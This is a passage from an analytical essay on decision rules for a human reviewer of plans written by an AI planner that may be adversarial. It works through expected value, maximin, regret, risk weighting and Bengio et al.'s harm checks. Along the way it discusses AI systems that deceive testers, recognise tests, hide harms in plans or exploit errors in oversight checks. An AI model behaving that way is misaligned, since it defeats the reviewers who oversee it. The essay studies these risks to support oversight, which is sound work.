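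A bound can also make distant events affect today's decisions. Wilkinson adapts an old objection from population ethics, in which someone has to study ancient Egypt before deciding what to do today. Suppose the reviewer's formula applies to everything that has ever happened, and past suffering already comes to a billion points. The reviewer should then decline a plan that could add another billion if $p$ is above about 1 in 3.9 million, instead of 1 in 7,800, even though the planner and the plan are the same. The threshold falls because, near the limit, another billion counts for only about 500, but the value of an ordinary gain of 100 shrinks by a larger factor, to about 0.0001.

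She could avoid this by counting only the difference her choice makes, though Beckstead and Thomas point to objections to that too. They add that someone who is merely unsure whether utility has a bound may not escape recklessness. If she applies expected utility to her uncertainty about which theory of value is right, and gives 1% weight to a theory without a bound, a harm of a trillion counts as at least 10 billion, and larger harms count for more, without limit. They see this partly as a reason to doubt that expected utility is the right way to handle such uncertainty.

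The reviewer also can't use a bound to decide which chances of deception are too small to matter, because choosing the bound sets that threshold. In the formula above, a bound of one million means that only an error check is needed when the chance of deception is below 1 in 18,000. A bound of one billion would move the threshold to 1 in 18 million, and she would need some other reason to prefer one bound to the other.

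### Ignoring small probabilities

A more direct remedy is to treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in a 1714 letter, and Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have recently defended versions of it. Monton argues that people live only once, and not long enough for long-shot gambles to average out. Smith argues that nobody can calculate probabilities with unlimited precision, so any rule must allow a margin of error. If people may ignore outcomes with zero probability, they may also ignore outcomes whose probability is within that margin of zero.

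Wilkinson replies that Smith's argument proves too much. If a rule for ignoring probabilities of zero needs a margin of one in a million, the new rule for ignoring anything below one in a million needs a margin too. That extends the rule to two in a million, then three, and eventually to every probability. Against Monton, he says that moral decisions differ from decisions about one's own life because many people make choices that affect the world, and gambles that would never succeed for one person may succeed when many people take them. Similarly, a country's thousands of reviewers might encounter a one-in-a-million deception that a single reviewer may never see.

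Ignoring very small chances also makes the result depend on how outcomes are counted. Suppose a reviewer ignores any outcome with a chance below 1 in 100,000. A 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe is well above this. But if she lists 1,000 different ways the catastrophe could happen, each with a chance of about 1 in a million, she ignores them all. Beckstead and Thomas suggest adding up the chances of every outcome at least as bad as a given one before comparing the total with the threshold. Even then, losing a trillion points with a chance just below the threshold never counts as worse than losing a single point with a chance just above it.

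In *Against the De Minimis Principle*, Stefánsson and Lundgren (2020) argue that every threshold of this kind either leads people to ignore risks they shouldn't, such as the certain death of a person, or is impossible to use for people with ordinary limits on their time and information. Suppose, for example, that each of 100,000 plans has an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. A reviewer who applies a slightly higher threshold to each plan will ignore every one of these risks, although the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 63%.

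She could apply the threshold to the total instead, but then she would have to know about every other plan that adds to it, including those that other reviewers are considering. Terje Aven and Seif have defended thresholds as useful for handling risk in practice. Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022) respond to that defence in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*

If a single AI system writes all 100,000 plans and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being adversarial, the chance of catastrophe is still 1 in 100,000, but every plan may hide a harm if the system is adversarial. The threshold lets the reviewer ignore a risk that is no more likely than one bad plan but could do up to 100,000 times the damage.

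Martin Smith's *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk* (2022) tries to avoid these difficulties by letting people ignore an outcome if it would be sufficiently abnormal, regardless of its probability. Winning a lottery is improbable but not abnormal, since some ticket has to win, whereas a sound bridge collapsing in calm weather would be abnormal because it would need a special explanation. Lundgren and Stefánsson have raised three objections to this theory too, and Smith responds to them in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*. The theory would be of limited help to a reviewer anyway, because models have deceived people in tests often enough that another model doing so would hardly be abnormal.

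The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel draws a different lesson from the paradox in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024). He argues that decision theory fails when values are huge, and that people can then set it aside without being irrational. Most people would treat Pascal's mugger this way. But someone reviewing a dangerous plan still has to make a decision, and she would need to know how large a harm has to be before decision theory fails.

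### When declining could be the catastrophe

So far, using the plan has been the only choice with a tiny chance of catastrophe. But declining it may carry one too, because the plan might have led to something that saved millions of lives.

Neil Manson discussed a version of the precautionary principle, which he called the catastrophe principle, under which the mere possibility of catastrophe rules out an activity. He compared it with Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss. A familiar objection to the wager is that a different god might reward disbelief. The catastrophe principle has the same weakness, since the precaution might also lead to catastrophe.

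Under strict maximin, any chance that declining ends in disaster is enough to remove the case for declining, as in the emergency described earlier. A reviewer using expected value can compare the chance of disaster from accepting the advice with the chance from declining it, and sometimes the two cancel. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider someone who worries that dropping a pencil might destroy the world. There is no plausible way for this to happen, so not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, and the expected losses balance. A reviewer can treat an AI's plan for a bus timetable in the same way, because she can imagine the old timetable leading to the end of civilisation as easily as the new one.

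The two chances no longer balance once she has a reason to think one is larger. If a plan gives the planner control of a power grid, she knows how the harm could happen and that some models have acted without permission. If the plan is for vaccination during an epidemic, she has an equally concrete reason to worry about declining it. The mere possibility that a plan has some unexpected benefit is a much weaker reason than either.

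With large enough stakes, even a small difference in probability matters. Suppose that using a plan has a 3 in 10 million chance of losing a billion points, and declining it has a 2 in 10 million chance of the same loss. The difference counts against using the plan by 100 points, which is more than she expects to gain from an honest plan after an error check. If the two chances were swapped, the difference would favour using the plan by the same amount. Few people could tell which of two such chances is larger.

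A better reason for caution may be that she can often decline a plan today and reconsider it next year, whereas some hidden harms are permanent. Tomasik makes this argument about molecular nanotechnology. If it works, people can have it for billions of years, so there is no hurry, while a mistake could increase suffering indefinitely. He thinks expected value therefore justifies a high degree of caution about transformative technologies, even without the precautionary principle. He also warns against too much delay, because less careful developers might build them first. The argument is weakest in an emergency, when a plan delayed by a year would come too late to help.

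### When the safety argument is wrong

A developer might try to settle the matter by showing that the chance of catastrophic deception is far below the reviewer's threshold. Ord and colleagues explain why such an argument may fail to reassure her, even if she can find nothing wrong with it. An expert's calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe if the argument is sound. If the argument has a chance $q$ of being flawed, the overall risk is

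$$(1-q)\,r_s + q\,r_f,$$

where $r_s$ is the expert's figure and $r_f$ is the risk if the argument is flawed.

In their example, a report estimates the risk of a catastrophe at 1 in a billion, but its argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. If the argument is flawed, the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The overall risk is then just over 1 in a million, about 1,000 times the report's estimate. If the risk given a flawed argument were 1% instead, the overall risk would be about 1 in 100,000.

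In plan review, this can reverse the decision. With a harm of a billion points and a risk of 1 in a billion, an error check is the best posture. If the risk is 1 in 100,000, the error check loses about 8,900 points on average, and the reviewer should decline. The developer's careful estimate of 1 in a billion barely affects the result, which depends on two rough guesses about what happens if the developer is wrong.

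A flaw rate of 1 in 1,000 is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading journals, and many flawed papers escape retraction. Experts also make mistakes when the stakes are high. American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium, and the bomb yielded 15. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

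The best-known case is a particle accelerator at Brookhaven in New York. Before it started up, physicists calculated that the chance of it destroying the Earth was below 2 in a billion per year. One argument was that similar collisions happen in nature and the Earth has survived them. Five years after the accelerator started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a gap in this argument. Nobody would be here to observe the Earth if it had been destroyed, so its survival doesn't show whether such collisions are safe or people have just been lucky. Tegmark and Bostrom's corrected calculation still put the risk below 1 in a trillion per year, but the physicists had missed a serious flaw in their original safety case.

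*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist spoke of a chance below 1 in $10^{40}$ that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a disaster. The paper objects that the chance of such an estimate being wrong is far greater than the estimate itself.

Ord and colleagues argue that a risk estimate of 1 in a billion has very little room to fall and a great deal of room to rise, though they agree that with ordinary probabilities an error could just as well mean that the true risk is lower. They also apply this reasoning to their own argument. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and people should take safety reports at face value, the remaining 10% raises the risk in their example from 1 in a billion to about 1 in 10 million.

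Developers can reduce this risk by giving more than one safety argument. If a second argument also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the two are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. If the risk of catastrophe when both are flawed is 1%, the overall risk falls to about 1 in 90 million, and an error check is again enough for a harm of a billion. But two arguments that rely on a model's behaviour in tests are not independent, because a model that recognises tests could undermine both. And if the flaw is that the planner has fooled its testers, 1% may be far too low an estimate of the risk of catastrophe.

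The reviewer should be equally suspicious of any argument that declining is safe. If officials claim that an old flood barrier has only a 1 in a billion chance of failing, their calculation may be flawed as well. Allowing for errors only in the argument that following the advice is safe would make declining look better than it is.

### Tiny chances and unknown ones

A reviewer may have good evidence that a probability is small, or may not know what it is. People who discuss AI disagree about which description fits. Conn (2017) interviewed AI researchers and philosophers for *Can We Properly Prepare for the Risks of Superintelligent AI?* Patrick Lin worried that some catastrophic risks might have a probability as low as 0.000001%, and that the large numbers attached to them would "break the formula" for expected utility. Bart Selman was quite certain that the risk from AI was not zero, and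 thought that even a small probability deserved serious attention from some researchers.

Lin's figure for the chance of catastrophic deception is 1 in 100 million. At that chance, a harm of a billion would call only for an error check, but the reviewer should decline if the harm is 100 billion, which is the kind of result Lin was worried about.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) rejects the comparison with Pascal's mugging, because the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". It accepts that these probabilities are imprecise and contested, but points out that this is common in risk management, which often has to rely on expert judgement. The survey that Tokson cites, in which most experts gave 10% or more, supports the claim that the probabilities aren't tiny. Sunstein, by contrast, treats the chance of horrific harm from AI as unknown, rather than as tiny or 10%.

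These claims are about AI as a whole, and the chance that one plan hides a catastrophe may be very different. A plan hides one only if the planner is adversarial, the plan gives it the means to do enormous damage, and it chooses this plan for that purpose. The published evidence leaves a wide range for the chance that the planner is adversarial, but that chance is too high to compare with the probabilities in Pascal's mugging. If it is 1%, and an adversarial planner has a 1 in a million chance of hiding a harm of a billion in this plan, the overall chance is 1 in 100 million, and an error check is enough. If an adversarial planner's chance of hiding that harm is instead 1 in 10,000, the overall chance is 1 in a million, and she should decline.

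Her uncertainty about the size of the possible harm may matter more than her uncertainty about $p$, and it is easier to reduce. She can find out what the plan would give the planner access to, and can often change it. If she can cap the harm at 10,000 instead of a billion, the value of $p$ above which she should decline rises from 1 in 7.8 million to 1 in 79, and evidence about the planner's honesty can affect her decision again.

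## Decision rules between expected value and maximin

Suppose the reviewer has capped the possible harm at 10,000, and her evidence puts $p$ between 0.1% and 1%. She still can't choose by expected value, because an error check is best at the bottom of that range and adversarial review is best at the top. Under maximin she would decline regardless of the range. Economists and philosophers have proposed several other rules, some of which require less information than expected value and some more.

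### A weight on the worst case

The economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested in 1951 that a person who knows nothing about the probabilities should look at both the best and the worst that each option could bring. She picks a weight $w$ between 0 and 1 to express how pessimistic she is, and gives each option the score

$$w\,\min_s u(a,s) + (1-w)\,\max_s u(a,s).$$

If $w$ is 1, this is maximin. If $w$ is 0, she looks only at the best case.

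In the worked example, each posture except declining does best with a fallible planner and worst with an adversarial one. The error check therefore scores $79.5(1-w) - 9{,}002w$, which is its expected value with $w$ in place of $p$. Her posture changes at the same two points as before, 0.56% and 1.27%. (The weight that Fudenberg and Liang put on the worst case works the same way.) Because the worst-case loss is about a hundred times the best-case gain, any weight that seems moderate leads to declining every plan, as maximin does. Someone who set $w$ at 10% might think of herself as an optimist, but she would still decline them all.

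The weight $w$ is also supposed to express an attitude rather than a belief, so it shouldn't change with new evidence. A reviewer who learned that her planner had passed a very hard test of honesty would have no reason to lower $w$. If she lowered it anyway, she would be using it as a probability.

Hurwicz's rule also leaves out every outcome between the best and the worst. Suppose a third kind of planner is careless, and two methods of review do equally well with an honest planner and equally badly with an adversarial one. With a careless planner, one method is worth 40 and the other −3,000. The rule ranks the two methods as equal, even if nearly every planner is careless.

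A defender of Hurwicz's rule can reply that it is meant for complete ignorance, where it has an advantage over assigning equal probabilities because splitting a state in two doesn't change the best or worst payoff, and so doesn't change the rule's scores. But a reviewer with test results and incident reports isn't completely ignorant, and she would be ignoring that information by using the rule.

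### The largest regret

Under minimax regret, the chooser picks the option whose largest regret across all states is smallest. An option's regret in a given state is the difference between the best payoff available in that state and the option's own payoff. *Regret-Minimizing Project Choice* (Guo and Shmaya, 2023) traces this approach to work by Wald in 1950 and Savage in 1951.

An error check gives the best available payoff if the planner is fallible (79.5), and declining gives the best if the planner is adversarial (0). The table gives the regrets for the usual hidden harm of 10,000 and for a harm of 100.

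| Review posture | Regret, fallible planner | Regret, adversarial planner, harm of 10,000 | Regret, adversarial planner, harm of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accept | 9.5 | 10,000 | 100 |
| Error check | 0 | 9,002 | 92 |
| Adversarial review | 28 | 4,015 | 55 |
| Decline | 79.5 | 0 | 0 |

For a harm of 10,000, declining has the smallest maximum regret, 79.5, so minimax regret agrees with maximin. For a harm of 100, the largest regrets are 100, 92, 55 and 79.5, so the reviewer should choose adversarial review. Maximin would still lead her to decline, because it leaves out the value of the good plans she gives up, which minimax regret includes. If a good plan were a cure worth a million points and the harm were 10,000, her largest regret would be 10,000 from accepting a plan unread and about 900,000 from declining it, so under minimax regret she should accept.

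Minimax regret is a clear improvement on maximin, but it still ignores how likely deception is. With a harm of 100, adversarial review has the highest expected value only when $p$, the probability that the planner is adversarial, is between 43% and 48%. A reviewer who follows minimax regret is therefore acting as if the odds that the planner is adversarial were nearly even. If $p$ is 1%, she does about 27 points worse per plan than she would with an error check.

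Another objection is that adding an option the reviewer would reject can change her decision. Suppose the reviewer facing a harm of 100 could also set a trap for the planner. It gains 30 points if it exposes an adversarial planner and loses 60 if it disrupts an honest planner's work. Its largest regret is 139.5, so she won't set it. But the trap raises the best payoff with an adversarial planner from 0 to 30, which raises the largest regret of adversarial review from 55 to 85. The largest regret of declining is still 79.5, so she should now decline.

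A defender might answer that missed opportunities matter, and that an official who has to account for a disaster will be asked about every option she passed over. That is true of officials, but the reviewer learns nothing from the trap about the planner or the two postures she is choosing between, and it's hard to see why the trap should make her more cautious.

She can reduce her largest regret by randomising. With a harm of 100, she could use adversarial review about three times in four and decline otherwise. Her average regret is then about 41 with either kind of planner, down from 55. Randomising matters more when the other party has information she lacks, a situation economists have studied in two models close to plan review.

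### Choosing how much to delegate

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation without Priors*, consider a principal who has to choose a number, such as the size of a reservoir on a scale from 0 to 1, and an agent who knows the right number. The agent always wants the reservoir to be larger than the right size by a fixed amount $b$. The principal loses the square of the difference between the size that gets built and the right size. She can't pay the agent, and she has no idea how likely each size is to be right, so she judges each rule by the largest loss it could lead to.

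Suppose first that she must announce one fixed set of permitted sizes. If she lets the agent choose freely, it overshoots by $b$ and she can lose $b^2$. If she ignores the agent and builds a reservoir of size 1/2, she can lose 1/4. He et al. prove that no fixed rule has a smaller worst-case loss than the better of these two. Any rule that responds to the agent's information exposes her to the agent's full bias in some state, so if she cares only about the worst state, she gains nothing from limiting the agent in other states.

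If $b$ is 1/2, full delegation and no delegation are equally good, each with a largest loss of 1/4. She could instead toss a weighted coin, building at size 1/4 with probability 1/3, whatever the agent would prefer, and letting it choose any size from 1/2 to 1 with probability 2/3.

| Right size | Loss if the size is fixed at 1/4 | Loss if the agent chooses from 1/2 to 1 | Average loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
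| 0 | 1/16 | 1/4 | 3/16 |
| 1/2 | 1/16 | 1/4 | 3/16 |
| 1 | 9/16 | 0 | 3/16 |

The fixed size does badly when the right size is large, and the permitted range does badly when the right size is small or medium. Mixing them reduces the largest average loss from 1/4 to 3/16.

The best possible rule brings it down further, to about 0.166. For a bias of 1/2, this rule always lets the agent choose a default size of about 0.41 but never a size between 0.41 and 0.59. Above that gap, the principal may offer an interval of permitted sizes, whose lower and upper limits she draws at random.

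The gap protects the default. When the right size is 0, the agent would like 0.5, so it would take 0.45 over 0.41 if 0.45 were on offer. The gap ends at 0.59 because 0.59 and 0.41 are equally far from 0.5, which leaves the agent indifferent between them. As the right size grows, the agent becomes willing to choose a size above the gap, and the principal learns something from that willingness. The random floor and ceiling stop any one state from being very bad for her.

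The principal's rule has a gap because she doesn't know the probabilities. If she did, and they were reasonably well behaved, her best rule would be a single unbroken interval.

The principal can also run the rule in stages. She draws and announces the floor, and the agent either keeps the default or asks to go on. If it asks, a lottery decides whether it gets the interval or has to take the default anyway. The rule stays optimal even if she knows only an upper limit on the agent's bias.

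This suggests that a reviewer of AI plans may be right to approve a small routine project and a large, well-justified one, but not a project slightly larger than routine. But the model doesn't show that minimax regret is better than maximin. The two rules coincide if the principal averages over her own coin tosses, because the best possible loss is zero in every state. The model also assumes that she can see the size the agent picks and knows which way the agent leans. An adversarial planner could propose a reservoir of exactly the right size with a harm hidden in its controls.

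### Asking for more than one proposal

Guo and Shmaya study a principal who approves or rejects projects. An agent knows which projects are available and decides which to propose. It can't invent a project or misstate what one is worth, but it can hide the ones it likes less. The principal's regret is the gap between what the best available project is worth to her and what she gets on average.

Suppose payoffs run from 0 to 1 for both parties, and the agent's favourite project is worth 1 to the agent and 1/2 to the principal. If the principal would approve this project, the agent may propose it and hide another worth 1 to her, leaving her with a regret of 1/2. If she would reject it, it may have been the only project available, and her regret is also 1/2. Any fixed rule for single proposals therefore exposes her to one of these losses.

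Random approval helps if the agent gets something from every project. Suppose each project is worth at least 1/2 to the agent. The principal should then approve any project worth at least 2/3 to her, and approve any other project with probability 1/2 divided by its value to the agent. The agent expects 1/2 from every project in the second group, whatever its value, so it gains nothing by hiding a project that is better for the principal. Her largest regret is 1/3.

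She does better still by letting the agent propose several projects, even when a project may be worth nothing to the agent. If the agent proposes only its favourite, she approves it half the time. If it also proposes the one she would prefer, she picks one of the two with equal probability. The agent gets 1/2 either way, so it is willing to propose both, and her regret falls to 1/4 in each case. Allowing more than two proposals doesn't lower her largest regret any further.

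A reviewer could copy part of this by asking the planner for its preferred plan and for the one it thinks she would choose. The second plan gives her a better fallback than rejection. But the planner's incentives depend on her sticking to the lottery, even when that means turning down a plan she can see is worth having. The scheme also requires her to know what a plan is worth once she has seen it. Guo and Shmaya assume that proposals are verifiable, but a hidden harm would prevent her from verifying a plan's worth.

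### The least favourable probability in a set

Maxmin expected utility keeps the probabilities but doesn't insist on a single figure. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler set it out in 1989. It is the second step of Stewart's two-step procedure, used on its own. Given a set $P$ of probabilities that she takes seriously, the chooser picks the option whose lowest expected utility is highest:

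$$\max_a \; \min_{p \in P} \; EV_p(a).$$

The rule can explain choices that no single probability can, of a kind Daniel Ellsberg made famous in 1961. Suppose a reviewer is offered bets on her planner and on the urn from earlier, in which five of the 1,000 balls are red. She may prefer a ticket that wins if a red ball is drawn to one that wins if her planner is adversarial, which implies that her $p$ is below 0.5%. She may also prefer a ticket that wins on any other colour to one that wins if her planner is honest, which implies that her $p$ is above 0.5%. Both choices make sense if her set of probabilities runs from 0.1% to 1%, because she judges each ticket on the planner by the figure that is worst for it, 0.1% for the adversarial ticket and 1% for the honest one.

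To allow this, Gilboa and Schmeidler weaken the independence axiom. It still applies when someone mixes each of two options with a fixed payoff, but not when they mix each with another uncertain option, because that option may act as a hedge.

The table applies the rule to the worked example with four different sets. The figures are the lowest expected values in each set.

| Values of $p$ in the set | Error check | Adversarial review | Decline | Choice |
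| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% to 0.5% | 34.1 | 31.2 | 0 | Error check |
| 0.1% to 1% | −11.3 | 10.8 | 0 | Adversarial review |
| 0.1% to 5% | −374.6 | −151.8 | 0 | Decline |
| 0% to 100% | −9,002 | −4,015 | 0 | Decline |

The rule is equivalent to expected value when the set contains a single probability, and to maximin when it contains every probability from 0% to 100%. Between these extremes, only the highest probability in the set affects the decision, as in Stewart's procedure. A reviewer who gives a range of 0.1% to 1% therefore acts the same way as one who gives 0.9% to 1%, although the second has much more reason to worry.

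The least favourable figure can differ between options when more than one probability is in doubt. In the emergency described earlier, declining meant relying on a human plan that might fail. Suppose its chance of failing is between 1% and 10%, and $p$ is between 0.1% and 5%. Accepting the AI's plan is worth at least −434, both kinds of review are worth slightly less at their lowest, and declining could be worth as little as −1,000. The reviewer should therefore accept the AI's plan, because doubt about the human plan now counts as well as doubt about the AI. Applying maximin to the possible disasters would still favour an option without review.

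Bayesians object that someone without a single probability is open to exploitation. Phillips-Robins describes the Dutch book argument, in which a bettor offers a person a series of bets. If the odds she accepts break the laws of probability, the bettor can arrange for her to lose whatever happens. The argument assumes that she will always take one side of a bet, which isn't true of a reviewer whose set of probabilities runs from 0.1% to 1%. She would pay at most 0.1 points for a ticket that pays 100 if her planner is adversarial, and she would sell such a ticket for no less than 1 point, so she would refuse to trade at prices in between.

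The rule always gives the reviewer a posture, but choosing the set of values for $p$ is a harder problem. If she can't defend 0.8% as her estimate, she may find it just as hard to defend 1% as the highest value worth considering, and the decision depends entirely on that value.

### Wider sets for higher stakes

The decision theorist Brian Hill has a partial answer. He replaces the single set with several nested sets, which represent how confident a person is. Our reviewer might be fairly confident that $p$ is between 0.1% and 0.5%, more confident that it is between 0.1% and 1%, and nearly certain that it is between 0.1% and 5%. The more that is at stake, the more confidence she should require before relying on a belief, and so the wider the set she should use.

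For a plan that could hide a harm of 10,000, she would run an error check if the stakes called for the narrowest set, choose adversarial review if they called for the middle set, and decline if they called for the widest. If the possible harm were only 1,000, all three sets would lead to an error check, so she could act on a firm estimate without having to defend it.

One might object that this counts the size of the harm twice, as raising $p$ as a precaution would. A defender of Hill can reply that the stakes change how sure the decision maker has to be, not what she believes, just as a court requires stronger proof to send someone to prison than to award damages.

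The proposal still needs a scale for how much confidence each level of stakes requires. Evidence about AI planners cannot supply it, because the scale is a judgement about how cautious to be. That may be an advantage in an organisation, because the people responsible for the consequences can set the scale in advance and leave the estimates to the reviewers. They would also have to define what counts as one decision, since a hundred plans from the same system may each have modest stakes while the decision to use the system at all has very high ones.

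### Extra weight on bad outcomes

A person may want to be cautious even when she knows the probabilities exactly. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, compares a career in law, which has a 99% chance of a modest success worth 1, with a career in music, which has a 10% chance of a success worth 10. Failure in either is worth 0, so music has the higher expected utility, 1 against 0.99. Someone with only one life to live may still prefer law, and Buchak thinks she can do so without being irrational or misjudging how much she would enjoy being a musician.

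On her account, a decision depends on utilities, probabilities and a risk function $r$, which says how much weight a person gives to the chance of doing better. For an option with two possible payoffs, the risk-weighted expected utility is

$$u_{\text{worse}} + r\big(P(\text{better})\big)\,\big(u_{\text{better}} - u_{\text{worse}}\big).$$

If $r$ leaves the probability unchanged, this is ordinary expected utility. If $r$ squares the probability, the 10% chance of success in music counts as 1%. Music is then worth 0.1 and law 0.98, and law would still rank higher if success in music were worth 90.

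We can apply this to the worked example by treating each planner's expected payoff as the outcome. If $p$ is 0.3%, the chance of the better outcome is 99.7%, which squares to about 99.4%.

| Review posture | Expected value | Risk-weighted value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error check | 52.3 | 25.1 |
| Adversarial review | 39.3 | 27.1 |
| Decline | 0 | 0 |

The reviewer who squares the chance of the better outcome should choose adversarial review, and the one who follows expected value should choose an error check. For small probabilities, squaring roughly doubles the weight on the worse outcome. Adversarial review is therefore best under this rule when $p$ is between about 0.28% and 0.64%, half the figures for expected value. Cubing would divide the expected-value figures by about three. This caution is moderate because the extra weight approaches zero as $p$ does, and a big enough benefit can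 always make up for a small chance of disaster.

The result depends on averaging within each type of planner. Buchak applies her rule to final consequences, and if the reviewer does the same with a single plan, the error check again scores higher than adversarial review, 8.9 against 4.3. Adversarial review more often rejects a good plan, and a cautious person dislikes that risk too.

The right calculation depends on how many plans there are. Buchak argues that people should evaluate whole series of choices, because repeating a gamble makes its result more predictable. Over many plans, the effects of a planner's honest mistakes nearly average out, but the effects of its motives don't, so a reviewer who will use the planner many times has good reason to save her extra caution for its motives.

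Giving bad outcomes extra weight violates the sure-thing principle, so the money pump with the reviewer's changed booking applies here. Buchak replies, in effect, that expected utility ignores a choice people have to make. Someone pursuing her aims wants the worse outcomes to be tolerable and the better ones to be very good, and the idea of rationality doesn't fix how she should trade these off. There are limits, however, and choosing law over music would be unreasonably timid if she had a 98% chance of success in music.

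Reasonable people differ in their attitudes to risk, which makes it hard to choose on their behalf. A reviewer who approves a plan for a city's water doesn't know how each resident feels about risk. Buchak proposes that if we don't know someone's attitude, we should presume that he gives worse outcomes as much weight as a reasonable person could, and so take a risk on his behalf only if every reasonable person would take it. She uses this principle to argue for costly limits on human activity to reduce even a fairly small risk of climate disaster, since the people who would suffer it aren't here to be asked.

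The principle suits a reviewer whose plan puts strangers in danger, but it works less well when the strangers also stand to gain. A patient who would gladly accept a small risk for a new medicine has grounds to complain if the reviewer declines it because someone more timid would have refused. The reviewer must also decide how cautious a reasonable person can be. If she settles on someone who squares the probability, her break-even points change by a factor of two, which is less than her uncertainty about $p$, a factor of ten or more.

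Buchak's later paper *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* favors giving bad outcomes extra weight over using a wide set of probabilities, because the former picks out the ethical facts that should matter to defenders of precaution. In practice, better evidence about $p$ removes a reviewer's reason for using a wide set, but not a reason for giving bad outcomes extra weight.

### Cautious but plausible theories

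In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) try to build a related kind of caution into AI systems. They ask how a safety check could reject dangerous actions without knowing which theory of the world is true. They imagine a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the evidence, one of whom is right. A vote could go wrong if that member is in the minority. Listening only to the member who predicts the most harm is safe, because the true risk can't be higher than the highest prediction. Some theories fit the evidence better than others, so the check should consider only those that are plausible enough.

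Suppose the reviewer has three theories about a plan.

| Theory | Plausibility | Chance that the plan does harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The planner is honest and careful | 70% | 0.1% |
| The planner is honest but overeager | 25% | 1% |
| The planner is deceptive | 5% | 50% |

She ranks them from most to least plausible and keeps a theory if its plausibility is at least a share $\alpha$ of the total for itself and all the theories above it. If $\alpha$ is 10%, she keeps the second theory, with 25 out of 95, and drops the third, with 5 out of 100. The highest remaining estimate of harm is then 1%. If $\alpha$ is 4%, she keeps the third theory too, and the highest estimate rises to 50%.

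A plain average over the three theories gives 2.8%. With the higher cut-off, the supposedly cautious estimate is lower than this average because it excludes the deceptive theory. If the reviewer's limit were 2%, the plan would pass the cautious check but fail the one based on the average.

Bengio and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the highest estimate on the list is at least the true risk at every stage, as long as $\alpha$ is smaller than $\delta$ times the true theory's initial plausibility. If that plausibility was 5%, and she accepts a 10% chance that the highest estimate falls below the true risk at some stage, $\alpha$ has to be below 0.5%. She doesn't know which theory is true, so she has to guess its initial plausibility. If she left the true theory off the list from the start, there is no guarantee.

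They tested such checks in a simulated game in which an agent chooses among ten actions for up to 25 turns and dies if a reward is too high. With $\alpha$ close to 1, the check rarely rejected anything and the agent often died. With $\alpha$ close to 0, it rejected almost every action, so the agent seldom died but earned very little. With intermediate values of $\alpha$, the results were similar to those of a plain average over the theories, sometimes with more deaths and less reward.

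Even a check that knew the true probabilities often failed when it allowed a 10% chance of harm per action. If each of 25 actions carried that chance, the agent would die 93% of the time. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an unsolved problem. They also ask how to stop the agent from learning to exploit errors in the check, just as an adversarial planner could exploit a human reviewer's errors.

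Later work proposes a separate system to apply the idea. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a "Scientist AI" that estimates the chance that another system's proposed action will do harm, and rejects the action if that chance is too high. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, develop the argument that such a system could be trusted. They would train it to explain a fixed body of evidence and never reward it for the effects of its answers, so that answers gain no advantage in training by steering people. Their proof assumes that dangerous predictors are rare to begin with and that training doesn't concentrate on them. They grant that neither the initial rarity nor the degree of concentration can be computed directly in practice.

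The check averages over theories instead of using the worst plausible one, and its caution comes from a strict threshold. It withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm too much compared with staying silent. Changes in log-odds depend on ratios, so a rise from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 counts about as much as a rise from 1% to 9%. A reviewer who worries about very large harms may welcome that, but it differs from expected value, under which the second rise is about 9,000 times worse.

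Bengio and colleagues also state that the comparison assumes silence is the conservative choice. They say the threshold needs separate analysis where withholding an answer carries its own risk. They require a second limit for the whole period of use, because many individually acceptable answers could add up to a serious risk.

An agent can also become cautious while maximising expected value. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) design such an agent in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*. Its real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it believes that a large loss, $-L$, is possible. Once it has learned to expect high rewards, it has little to gain and much to lose from trying anything new. If its expected reward falls to −1 or lower, it hands control to a trusted mentor. For example, if it expected either a reward of 1 or a loss of 999 from then on, it would hand over control once the chance of the loss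 reached 1 in 500.

Ebtekar and Cohen contrast this with maxmin expected utility because their agent needs only one prior, spread over all the computable environments it might be in. They prove that the agent eventually does at least nearly as well as its best mentor almost all the time, and that it never causes a sufficiently simple kind of unprecedented event before a mentor has. This safety depends on the mentor knowing a safe action. For the reviewer, the equivalent condition is that declining is safe, which no decision rule can guarantee.

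The table shows what each rule requires and the result it gives in the worked example. The hidden harm is 10,000 unless otherwise noted.

| Rule | What the reviewer must supply | Posture |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected value | Payoffs and a single $p$ | Error check if $p$ is below 0.56%, adversarial review up to 1.27%, declining above that |
| Hurwicz's rule | Payoffs and a weight on the worst case | The same, with the weight in place of $p$ |
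| Risk-weighted utility, squaring | Payoffs, a single $p$ and a risk function | Error check if $p$ is below 0.28%, adversarial review up to 0.64%, declining above that |
| Maxmin expected utility | Payoffs and a set of values for $p$ | Adversarial review for 0.1% to 1%, declining for 0.1% to 5% |
| Hill's rule | Payoffs, nested sets and a scale linking stakes to confidence | Any of the three, depending on which set the stakes require |
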